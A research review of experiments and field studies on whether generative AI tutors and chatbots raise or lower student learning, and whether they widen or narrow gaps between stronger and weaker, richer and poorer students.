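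*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) suggests that the same model can help some students learn and only do the work for others. The 211 undergraduates in the experiment had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students in a randomly chosen half of the sessions could use AI, with GPT-4o open in a browser tab. On tests taken without AI, these students scored 0.28 SD higher than the others immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later. But those who mainly had the AI write for them handed in better essays the first time and had no advantage when they wrote without it a week later. This last comparison is weak because these students made up only 9 per cent of the AI users and chose to use it that way.

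A stronger model could raise a paying student's marks while reducing how much she learns, if she uses it to skip practice. The gap in marks between richer and poorer students would then widen, while the gap in learning might narrow. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report from a workshop on assessment in computing courses, warns that students without paid tools do worse on assignments where a better tool produces better work. When teachers also grade evidence of how students worked, such as drafts, a better tool can make that evidence more convincing. The grade then partly measures what a student can afford, and the teacher can't tell what it represents.

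### Do limits and study features matter more?

For school-level work, model strength now probably matters less than whether students can use the AI for long enough and whether it makes them do the work. The cheap models in *StudentBench* taught high-school algebra about as well as the expensive ones. Students sent an average of 13 to 35 messages in an hour, depending on the model. Under ChatGPT's old free limit of ten messages every five hours, a student would have lost the stronger model partway through. If the weaker one teaches nearly as well, the switch would have made little difference to her learning, but a limit that ended the session could have made much more. Limits on file uploads may also matter, for example when a student needs help with a long reading.

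The evidence on study features is mixed. In an early pilot with 326 maths sessions, Northcutt and colleagues found gains of 14.3 points when the tutors had short instructions and 8.9 when they had detailed ones, which included asking students to try a problem before getting hints. In later groups, two other models did better with the detailed instructions, by 3.6 and 4.6 points. The difference was not statistically significant for any individual model, and the later groups did not study at the same time. Instructions could matter as much as the choice of model, but these results don't show which instructions work best.

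Stronger models are more likely to be worth paying for in advanced courses, where a cheap model may fail to follow a long proof or find a bug in a large program. Students on those courses have usually already done well at school, so any extra learning there would tend to widen the gap between them and lower-attaining students.

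## Which students gain most from AI built to tutor?

A learning gap can grow even when every student has the same AI model, because some students may learn more from it than others. The best evidence on who learns most comes from trials of AI tutors. Unlike ordinary chatbots, these tutors have guardrails that make them give hints and questions instead of answers. In most of the trials, a teacher or a course requirement also made sure that students used the tutor. Few students use such tools when nobody requires it.

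Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 causal studies of AI in education in their November 2026 update of the Stanford review, up from 20 in March. But results differ among the trials that report them by prior attainment. Stronger students gained most in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, while beginners gained most in Taipei.

### Where stronger students gained more

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 and over, in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Fab AI, which works on technology for the children who are learning least, led the evaluation. Within each school and year group, researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, while the other classes had their usual lessons. All the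 Gemini classes used the same strong model, Gemini Pro, so differences in access can't explain why some pupils in those classes gained more than others.

Teachers set the goal of each lesson, paired pupils at a shared tablet or computer, walked round while they worked and then led a class discussion. One pupil typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles each lesson. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training. According to attendance records, 69 per cent of pupils in the Gemini classes got at least the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2 per cent of its messages.

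An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. After adjusting for earlier scores, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher than the others. This intent-to-treat effect is large by Kraft's benchmarks for education, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49.

The effect depended on where a pupil started. Google & Fab AI's estimates give

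$$\text{effect in SD} = 0.250 + 0.195 \times \text{starting maths score}$$

where an average pupil has a starting score of 0 and a pupil one SD above average has a score of 1. The stronger of two pupils, one SD above average, gained about 0.45 SD (0.250 + 0.195). The weaker, one SD below, gained about 0.06 (0.250 − 0.195). The tutor therefore widened the gap between them by 0.39 SD, assuming that the effect changes at a steady rate across the range. Unlike many claims about who benefits, this one rests on a direct test of the difference (p = 0.002), and the interval for the widening runs from about 0.15 to 0.63 SD. Pupils' starting scores were slightly less spread out than the scale implies, with an SD of about 0.85, so a typical strong pupil and a typical weak one moved apart by nearer 0.33.

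By the same estimates, two pupils in the same school and year who started two SD apart finished about 0.37 SD apart after ordinary lessons and about 0.76 SD apart after lessons with Gemini. The gap shrank in both groups, but much less in the Gemini classes. It probably shrank in both because scores on any one test are partly luck, and pupils who were lucky on the first test tend to do worse on the next.

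Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, written for Google DeepMind, that pupils with stronger maths benefited most. He converts the average gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. On that scale, the gap between the two pupils widened by about two years. Such conversions are rough, but if it is reasonable to convert the average gain this way, it is also reasonable to convert the gap.

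Some of this pattern may reflect age rather than attainment. The trial covered grades 7 and 8, and pupils with Gemini finished about 0.35 SD ahead in grade 8 but 0.08 SD behind in grade 7. Both grades took the same test, so the older pupils probably started with higher scores. Google & Fab AI tested the splits by grade and by starting score separately, so the results don't show how much one explains the other. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so the small loss there may well be due to chance.

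A World Bank trial in Nigeria, published in 2025, found a similar pattern. For six weeks, secondary-school students used Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, in after-school English sessions guided by teachers. Their English scores rose by about 0.23 SD relative to the comparison group. Students at all levels benefited, but girls and students with higher prior attainment gained more. The comparison students had no after-school sessions, so part of the gain may come from the extra hours of study. The Sierra Leone trial avoids that problem because Gemini replaced ordinary maths lessons instead of adding to them.

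### A tutor that chooses the next problem

Beginners did better in Taipei, where the experiment changed something other than access to a chatbot. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course for students at ten high schools. Every student had the same lectures and the same AI tutor, which held back answers until a student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly gave half of the students a fixed series of practice problems in each module, from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem as follows:

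1. A language model reads the student's code edits and conversations with the tutor. It estimates how many serious attempts the last problem took and how productive the conversation was.
2. The algorithm updates its estimates of the student's starting level, how fast she learns and the highest level she could reach in that module.
3. It simulates many possible series of problems and finds the one that should leave her performing best.
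4. It gives her the first problem in that series, and starts again when she has solved it.

The conversations matter because beginners rarely solve a programming problem on the first attempt, often due to a typo. An algorithm given only right and wrong answers would estimate that they never learn anything.

Students took the final exam on paper without devices, so it measured learning rather than assisted performance. Students given adaptive problems scored 0.156 SD higher on average than those given the fixed order. The advantage was a statistically significant 0.215 SD among students who described themselves as new to Python or nearly so, but close to zero (0.008 SD) among those with intermediate or proficient skills.

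That contrast suggests that beginners gained more but doesn't establish it. In a direct comparison, the effect for experienced students was 0.249 SD lower than for beginners, with a p-value of 0.066, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to about half an SD. The evidence for a difference by type of school is weaker. Students in less selective schools gained 0.173 SD and those in more selective schools 0.039 SD, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.33).

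If the estimate for beginners is right, adaptive problems cut the learning gap between experienced students and otherwise similar beginners by more than half. Experienced students finished 0.41 SD ahead with the fixed order and about 0.17 SD ahead with adaptive problems (0.414 − 0.249).

The trial has several limitations. Students rated their own Python skills and took no test beforehand. Chung and colleagues also left 154 final-year students out of their main analysis, because delays left the algorithm working for only about half of their shortened course. With these students included, the average effect fell to 0.116 SD and was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. Participants had also volunteered for a course that could help their college applications, and those new to Python were not necessarily weak in other subjects. The Hechinger Report, an American education news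 site, notes that many participants were highly motivated and had highly educated parents, and that the approach may not work as well for students who are behind at school.

Adaptive problems seem to have worked mainly by keeping students working for longer. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but according to The Hechinger Report, students with adaptive problems spent about three more minutes on each. They spent roughly an hour in total per module, while the others spent half an hour or less. Chung and colleagues calculate that the extra time and attempts can explain almost all of the gain. This calculation is less certain than the main result because the researchers randomised the order of problems, not the time students spent. It does fit the common idea that people persist with problems that are hard but solvable.

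### What AI adds to practice software

The Sierra Leone and Taipei studies do not show what an AI tutor adds to the practice software that many schools already use. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee. For one maths lesson in March 2026, pupils watched a short video and worked through exercises on NUMI, a platform the researchers' team had built. All pupils got immediate feedback and worked solutions. A randomly chosen half also had an AI tutor, which could suggest a first step and took pupils through the problem after a mistake.

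The researchers also varied, again at random, how pupils moved through the lesson. Half had to answer three questions in a row correctly before going on to the next part, while the rest could move on more or less when they liked. The idea was that pupils who couldn't skip ahead would have more reason to listen to a tutor and find out what they got wrong.

About a week later, pupils took a test of four questions, two on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they had not. Among pupils who could move on freely, the AI tutor made almost no difference. Among those who needed three right answers in a row before moving on, 40.2 per cent of pupils with AI got the question on the first practised exercise right, compared with 37.0 per cent of those without it. This difference of about 3 points is small and of borderline significance (p = 0.065), but practice without AI raised scores on that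 exercise by only about 4 points compared with the topic pupils hadn't practised.

On its own, the three-in-a-row rule did not improve test scores, although it raised the share of pupils who got three right answers in a row by 29 percentage points. A school that judged the rule by NUMI's progress reports would have considered it a great success.

The AI tutor had its main effect after pupils made mistakes. Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next attempt right, and they needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer. They also took nearly three minutes longer to reach it, so they answered fewer questions in the lesson and fewer of them got to the later material.

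Weaker pupils make more mistakes, so they would get more of the tutor's help, but each mistake also takes up time, and in a 50-minute lesson they might never reach the harder exercise. The trial can't show which effect is bigger. Oreopoulos and colleagues point out that a four-question test makes it hard to compare pupils with different prior attainment. Even with 6,000 pupils, the average benefit was barely detectable, and a difference between stronger and weaker pupils would be harder still to detect. The researchers also report that the AI seemed to help more on harder questions, but this doesn't show which pupils benefited, because a question that is hard for one pupil may be routine for another.

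### AI tutors and human teachers

Better-off families can hire human tutors, so the effect of AI tutors on the learning gap depends partly on how they compare with human ones. The British government plans to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils, according to *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), a report in the education magazine *Tes*. If AI is a poor substitute for a human tutor, such a scheme could still help pupils who would otherwise have no tutor, but it would not put them level with pupils who have a good one.

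The Tes report concerns a study that the exam board and publisher Cambridge University Press & Assessment announced on 1 December 2026. 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua news agency report, describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 in England to three groups. One group used an AI tutor from Khan Academy, an American educational non-profit, another had one-to-one help from a teacher, and the third had a search engine with its AI features switched off. The students worked on difficult maths problems in two 20-minute rounds. Both the AI and the teachers gave hints rather than answers.

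The AI may have helped students keep trying, but teachers were better at helping them master the problems and at reducing stress. Cambridge University Press & Assessment describes teaching with AI as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition (*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*). Tes reports that the AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback.

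The analysis covered 149 students. If the three groups were about equal, each had around 50 students. A comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 SD or more, so the study is much too small to show whether strong or weak students lose more by having an AI in place of a teacher. It also covers only 40 minutes with one product, which may be weaker or stronger than other AI tutors.

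A trial at Harvard found the opposite. Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics undergraduates study one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group work and discussion. They learned about twice as much with the AI, and in less time. The Harvard students shared a teacher with a whole class, whereas the Cambridge students had a teacher to themselves, and an AI that teaches better than a class may still teach worse than a private tutor. That can't fully explain the difference, though, because human tutors on video calls did no better than AI tutors in the GRE experiment with 13 AI models. We can also learn little from the Harvard trial about students with low prior attainment, since Harvard admits hardly any.

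A human and an AI can also tutor together. Google and Eedi, a British maths-learning company, ran an exploratory trial with 165 students in British secondary schools. Students got help by text chat, either from human tutors or from LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with human tutors checking what it wrote. The researchers then measured how well students solved new problems. A reader's comment on Craig's blog post *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* gives results of 55.8 to 65.4 per cent for human tutors alone and 61.1 to 71.2 per cent for the supervised AI.

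The supervised AI was about 5.5 points ahead of the human tutors working alone, but the difference does not appear to be statistically significant. Although the overlap between their ranges doesn't prove this, a rough calculation from the same figures supports it. The uncertainty runs from about 1.5 points behind to 12.5 points ahead. The AI was probably at least as good as the human tutors, and 165 students are too few to say more.

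A larger trial should be more informative. Its registration, Brazão (2026), *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, lists four groups. One uses an AI tutor that has each student's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum. Another uses a version that has only general information about teaching the topic, and a third works with expert human tutors. The main measure is a standardised maths test, not one of Eedi's own quizzes. Eedi said in *Launched* that it expected results in summer 2026.

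When AI supports a human tutor, the students who gain most may be those with the weakest tutors. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier American trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests to tutors what to say next. Students whose tutors had the tool were more likely to master maths topics, and the gains were especially large for students whose tutors had low initial ratings. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. If disadvantaged schools have less experienced tutors, a tool like this could narrow the gap between schools, even if all the students of any one tutor gained equally.

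### How the researchers explain who gained

Google & Fab AI say that new educational technology often widens gaps in achievement, and that better accuracy, explanation or personalisation won't fix this by itself. They suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills hold weaker pupils back. Their data give little support to the reading explanation, since pupils with higher reading scores at the start did not gain more from Gemini, and those at the lowest reading level gained about as much as the rest. The trial can't rule reading out, though, because average scores were so low that it may have included few fluent readers. In focus groups, teachers did mention gaps in reading and digital skills.

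The researchers could not check the chats for a better explanation, because pupils shared devices and nobody could match a conversation to one pupil's test score. For example, the stronger pupil in each pair may have done most of the thinking, even though the two took turns typing.

Chung and colleagues attribute beginners' gains to problems matched to their level. A fixed series of problems suits the average student and can't adjust to one who learns more slowly. In a pilot analysis of only 28 students, harder problems helped those who already knew Python but not beginners. Chung told The Hechinger Report that "students usually don't know what they don't know", and so can't ask a chatbot the right questions. An algorithm can pick the next problem without relying on their questions.

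The trials differ in who set the level of the work, as well as in what the AI was up against.

| Trial | What the comparison group had | Who set the level of the work | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Usual maths lessons | Teacher, for the whole class | Pupils with higher prior attainment |
| Nigeria | No after-school sessions | Teacher, for the whole class | Students with higher prior attainment |
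| Taipei | The same AI tutor with a fixed order of problems | Software, for each student | Probably beginners |
| Hamilton County | The same software without AI | Researchers, for each grade | Unclear |

In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, the teacher chose a topic for everyone, and the chatbot responded to whatever students typed. A pupil who already understood most of the topic could ask about the part she had missed, while one who was two years behind might not have known what to ask. Software that picks a problem for each student removes some of that disadvantage. This may explain the pattern, but students in the three countries also differed in age, subject and motivation, and the researchers measured prior attainment in different ways.

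The Taipei result is compatible with the other two. All of the Taipei students had the chatbot, so the trial shows who gained from a better order of problems, not from the chatbot itself. Experienced students may have learned more from talking to it, as stronger pupils seem to have done in Sierra Leone, while the adaptive problems helped beginners catch up. To find out, researchers would have to give some classes a chatbot alone, some a chatbot with adaptive problems and some neither, and test everyone's attainment at the start.

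## When does AI use lower learning, and for whom?

Students in the tutoring trials mostly had both guardrails and supervision, but a student doing homework at home with an ordinary chatbot has neither. She can ask it to explain a step she doesn't understand, or she can outsource the homework to it and skip the practice.

Before chatbots, students usually had to practise to earn their homework marks. Outsourcing is tempting because they can now get a better mark with less practice. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found this pattern in the records of nine Chinese secondary schools. Among students who did not use AI, those with better homework marks also did better in exams, but among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the best homework did worst in exams. AI users with average homework marks spent 62 minutes on an assignment, while those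 with marks 20 per cent higher spent 43.

Students who use AI may not notice that they are learning less. In earlier research on classroom teaching, students who had to work harder at first took the effort as a sign that they were learning less. A chatbot that removes the effort can therefore feel like a better way to study.

### A trial with and without guardrails

The clearest evidence that a chatbot can cause this harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. About fifty maths classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every question resembled a practice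 problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes used only their textbooks and notes. Others had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The rest had the same model with guardrails. It was instructed to give hints but never the full solution, and its instructions included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

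Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice and 17 per cent lower in the exam. Pupils with the guarded version scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the textbook group averaged only 32 out of 100 in the exam and that the plain chatbot lowered this by 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The guarded version lowered it by 0.4 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2, so the guardrails removed most of the harm.

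The loss seems to have come from pupils copying the plain chatbot's answers rather than from its mistakes. Depending on the session, between half and two-thirds of pupils' first messages either asked for the answer or repeated the question. The chatbot was often wrong. When the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, and most of its errors came from using the wrong method. But Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that pupils did especially badly on exam questions resembling the problems it got wrong, as they should have if its errors had misled them.

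Pupils misjudged the effect of both versions. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the textbook group, and those with the guarded version thought they had done better in the exam, although they had not.

The draft also splits the effects by prior attainment, measured by the previous year's grades. The effects are in points out of 100, relative to similar pupils in the textbook group.

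| Tool | Pupils | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Below the median | +17.8 | −4.2 |
| Plain chatbot | Above the median | +10.1 | −6.8 |
| Guarded version | Below the median | +38.0 | −1.4 |
| Guarded version | Above the median | +34.3 | +0.5 |

With the plain chatbot, weaker pupils gained significantly more during practice, so the gap in assisted performance narrowed by about 8 points. In the exam, stronger pupils lost 2.6 points more than weaker ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range, from 7 points more to 2 points less, is too wide to show whether the learning gap changed. Access to a private tutor, which 62 per cent of pupils had, did not significantly change the loss.

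### Two and a half years in a Chinese county

In the Turkish trial, pupils practised with a tool that the researchers supplied and were tested minutes later. Strömberg and colleagues studied students who chose their own tools and used them for months or years. Their data cover 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90 per cent of secondary students in a county in central China, over 30 months. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked students whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80 per cent used it, up from almost none in 2022, and the popular tools included the general assistants Doubao and DeepSeek.

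Since nobody had randomly given students AI, the researchers used the fact that students started at different times. Their method, called staggered difference-in-differences, has five steps:

1. Take the students who started using AI in a particular month, and find their average exam score in the month before.
2. Calculate how much their average had changed by some later month.
3. Calculate the change over the same period among students who had still not used AI by June 2025.
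4. Subtract the non-users' change from the users' change.
5. Repeat this for every starting month, and average the results according to how long students had been using AI.

For students who started in month *g*, the effect by month *t* is

$$\text{effect}(g,t) = (Y^{\text{users}}_t - Y^{\text{users}}_{g-1}) - (Y^{\text{never}}_t - Y^{\text{never}}_{g-1})$$

where *Y* is a group's average score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users fall from 100 to 83 while non-users fall from 100 to 98. The estimated effect is −17 − (−2) = −15.

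The calculation is right only if, without AI, the users' scores would have changed by the same amount as the non-users' scores. Nobody can observe that, but before the users started, the two groups' scores moved together and differed by only about 0.2 per cent. The groups were also similar in family background and early exam results.

After six months of AI use, students' homework marks were 18 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been, and an assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64. But their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower, with the largest losses in politics and geography and the smallest in Chinese. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24 per cent lower in senior high school entrance exams and 18 per cent lower in university entrance exams.

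The loss fell mainly on students who appeared to outsource their homework. Strömberg and colleagues put students in this group if they finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, which is faster than the quickest non-users. The group included 58 per cent of all AI users and 81 per cent of those who had used AI for more than five months. Students in the group had high homework marks and very low exam marks. AI users who took between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time, and had better homework marks.

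This comparison suggests that AI lowered learning by replacing practice, and that an hour of homework taught as much with AI as without it. But students chose how long to spend, and the AI users who took longer may have had parents who watched them more closely, or may have known better how to study with a chatbot. Their ability doesn't explain the result, because they had been average students beforehand.

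### How far to trust the Chinese estimates

The starting dates come from students' memories. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for each tool, but nobody checked whether they did. If students had reported starting later than they did, their exam scores should have begun to fall before the reported month, but the scores did not. If students had reported starting too early, the loss would seem to build up more slowly but end up the same size.

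Those arguments deal with wrong dates but not with students who hid their AI use. The survey reached students through class chat groups that their teachers used, so some may not have wanted to admit using AI. If AI users whose marks had held up were more likely to deny it, the non-users would look better than they were and the estimated loss would be too large.

The size of the loss is the main reason for caution. A 20 per cent fall is 1.4 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile of non-users to about the 8th. The SD figure is so large partly because each student's monthly score is an average over seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less between students than marks in a single subject. In maths alone the loss was 0.84 SD, which would still take a student from the 50th percentile to the 20th. By Kraft's benchmarks, a gain of 0.20 SD is large.

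Strömberg and colleagues note that their 20 per cent loss is close to the 17 per cent found in Turkey. The percentages are hard to compare, though, because the Turkish exam was so difficult that 17 per cent of the average mark was only about 5 points. Measured in standard deviations, the Chinese loss in maths was about four times the Turkish one. Months of outsourcing work to AI could well do more damage than a single practice session, but the Turkish trial does not confirm a loss as large as the Chinese one.

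AI users saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, about 5 or 6 per cent of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource smaller tasks too, and that they learn less in class because they haven't practised. Another possible explanation is that something else changed when students started using AI, such as an illness or a loss of interest in school. The researchers looked for falls of 20 per cent within six months among students who weren't using AI and found only five, so ordinary setbacks are unlikely to explain the result.

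The entrance exam results are less certain than the monthly ones. Across all AI users, the average loss on each exam was only 7 per cent. The figures of 18 and 24 per cent apply to students who started by mid-2023, when few students used AI. Students also take each exam only once, so the researchers couldn't follow the same students over time and instead compared students who had used AI for different lengths of time. The early starters may have differed from the rest. Still, the loss could plausibly take about two years to appear in full, because an entrance exam covers several years of material and recent starters had learned most of it before they used AI.

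Studies from elsewhere also suggest that AI use can lower learning. Fan describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered fell, and their unsupervised scores rose. Fan also reports a set of trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. AI use probably lowered learning in the Chinese county, but the loss may have been much smaller than 1.4 SD.

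### A smaller gap because strong students learn less

In China, AI use lowered exam scores most among high achievers. Strömberg and colleagues divided students into thirds by their exam scores in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. After at least six months of AI use, monthly exam scores were 24 per cent lower in the top third and 16 per cent lower in the bottom third. Students in the top third were also about 3 percentage points more likely to use AI. If 83 per cent of the top third and 80 per cent of the bottom third used it, both groups would know less than before, and the gap between them would shrink by about 7 per cent of the average score (0.83 × 24 − 0.80 × 16), or about half an SD.

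The entrance exams give mixed support for this narrowing. On the senior high school exam, AI users in the bottom third scored 4.5 per cent lower than similar non-users, and those in the top third scored 7.2 per cent lower. On the university exam, the loss was about 5.5 per cent in both groups. These averages include many students who had only recently started using AI. The paper does not establish why strong students lost more in monthly exams. They may have been learning more from their homework, so skipping it hurt them more.

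The same losses widened the gap between boys and girls. Girls already had higher exam scores, and AI use lowered boys' scores by 21.6 per cent and girls' by 18.4 per cent. Most of the difference in losses arose because boys reported using AI for more hours. Scores fell by about 5 per cent for students who used AI for less than an hour a week and by about 30 per cent for those who used it for five hours or more.

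### A course assistant that few students used

An AI assistant at the University of Maryland seems to have hurt students from less educated families most. The provost asked for a trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay, *Same researcher, opposite results*, 2026). Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, 2026). The courses had 2,379 undergraduates. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using course materials the instructor had selected.

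Among sections of the same course, students with the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower than those without it. Their participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was also 0.90 SD lower. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, adds the result for all the courses, including similar but not identical courses whose instructors the researchers had matched. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, a difference significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. In both analyses, the estimated loss for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, was more than twice that for other students.

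If these estimates are right, giving every student on a course the same assistant widened the gap by background. There are two strong reasons to doubt them. The first is that the trial had only 30 instructors. The researchers randomised instructors, and a strict marker lowers the grades of a whole section, so the 2,379 students provide much less information than if they had been randomised individually. If instructors' average grades had an SD 0.4 times that of students' grades, two groups of 15 instructors would typically differ by about 0.15 SD through luck alone, and by 0.29 SD or more about one time in twenty. The analysis of identical courses avoids comparing different subjects, but it uses fewer instructors, and splitting students by family background makes the estimates even less precise.

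The second reason is that few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 per cent of the students who had access opened it, and 40 per cent of those did so only once. If the assistant harmed only its users, an average loss of 0.37 SD across all students with access would require a loss of about 2.5 SD per user (0.37 ÷ 0.15). No plausible amount of outsourcing to this tool could cause a loss that large. Bartanen argues that any real effect must have come about in another way.

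The assistant also did little tutoring. Only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term, and Liu and colleagues report that about 74 per cent of requests sought information, explanations or solutions. Homework marks rose in Turkey and China but not in this trial, so the results do not look like students outsourcing their work. Instructors who knew that students had an assistant may have changed how they taught or used the course website. Grades are also an imperfect measure of learning, because they can include the assignments and quizzes that students were skipping. The trial is a good reason not to assume that a course assistant will help, but it is weak evidence that one harms first-generation students.

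### Open access does not always do harm

An unrestricted chatbot can also help students learn, as it did in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to study with a textbook alone or with a textbook and an AI tutor. The tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use it only after reading on their own did significantly worse than those who could use it throughout.

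The purpose of the work may explain why the results differed from those in Turkey. Fischer and colleagues' students were studying for an exam that rewarded good scores, so an answer they didn't understand was of little use to them. The Turkish pupils also earned marks for the practice problems, and copying answers raised those marks immediately. The risk to learning is probably greatest when a chatbot can complete graded work and nobody checks how the student did it.

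### Can lacking AI protect a student?

If the Chinese estimates are roughly right, students who never used AI, including some of the poorest, avoided a real loss. Students whose families earned between 5,000 and 10,000 yuan a month were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI than those whose families earned less than 200. If every user lost 20 per cent, the better-off group's average would fall by 2.2 per cent more (0.11 × 20), or about 0.15 SD. The learning gap between the two groups would narrow because AI harmed a smaller share of the poorer students.

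But most of the non-users in the Chinese county probably could have used AI and chose not to. Students who make that choice may be more determined or have stricter parents than students who can't get AI, so those without access might gain less from not using it. They would also lack a good source of explanations and get lower homework marks than their classmates. The lower marks might matter little in a school system that selects students by closed-book exam, but where coursework counts, these students could know more than their classmates and still rank below them.

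Students can also be affected by other people's AI use. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a randomised trial in which researchers gave teachers an AI assistant. The teachers' students became less motivated, and those of already weak teachers scored lower in their final exams. In China, however, Strömberg and colleagues found no sign that non-users' scores changed when more of their classmates used AI.

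To find out whether lack of access protects learning, researchers would need to vary access at random. They could assign some schools to block general chatbots on school devices and ask parents to do the same at home, others to hold supervised homework sessions with AI allowed, and the rest to change nothing. Because students have phones, researchers would have to check how much AI use fell. After a year, every student would take the same closed-book exam, and researchers would test whether the effect differed by prior attainment and family income. If supervised sessions raised scores as much as blocking did, the protection would come from doing the homework, and poorer students could get it without giving up AI.

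## Do writing and problem-solving aids help weaker performers catch up?

Weak students who outsource their homework can hand in work that looks as good as a strong student's. Early experiments on adults found that AI had a similar effect on office work, which led some economists to think it might reduce inequality between workers.

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks, such as emails and press releases, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT raised the quality of the writing by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time it took by about 0.83 standard deviations, and the weaker writers gained more. Because all the participants were graduates, the experiment compared better and worse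 writers within a fairly narrow group.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found the same pattern in a real workplace. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 working paper, novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34 per cent. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The system was trained on successful conversations, so it could suggest replies to novices that a good agent might have typed.

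Occasionally the system went down, and agents had to answer customers by themselves. *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that agents who had been using the system still did better than those who had never had it. This is a good test of what they had learned, because nobody could prepare for an outage. In a blog summary of the study, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that the lasting gains were largest among agents who had used the system most and followed its suggestions closely.

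However, agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been quicker learners anyway. Customers also tend to ask the same things, so agents may have remembered good answers to familiar questions, which would help a student much less in an exam with new ones. An average gain among past users also does not show whether novices kept more of it than experts.

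### Essays, exams and debates

Students' written work also tends to converge when they have AI. In an experiment published in 2025, each student wrote one essay with AI and one without, and the researchers analysed the quality of the writing by computer. Everyone's writing improved with AI, and the weaker writers' improved most. Better writers did not seem to use the tool in more sophisticated ways. An experiment like this can exaggerate how much weaker writers catch up if it judges skill by the essay written without AI. Some students will have written that essay on a bad day, and their other one would have been better even without AI.

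The gap can also narrow because strong students do worse. *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?* (Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues) studied time-pressured business-school exams at Aarhus University in Denmark. Low performers did better with AI, while high performers did worse. Interviews suggested that the low performers were copying what the chatbot wrote.

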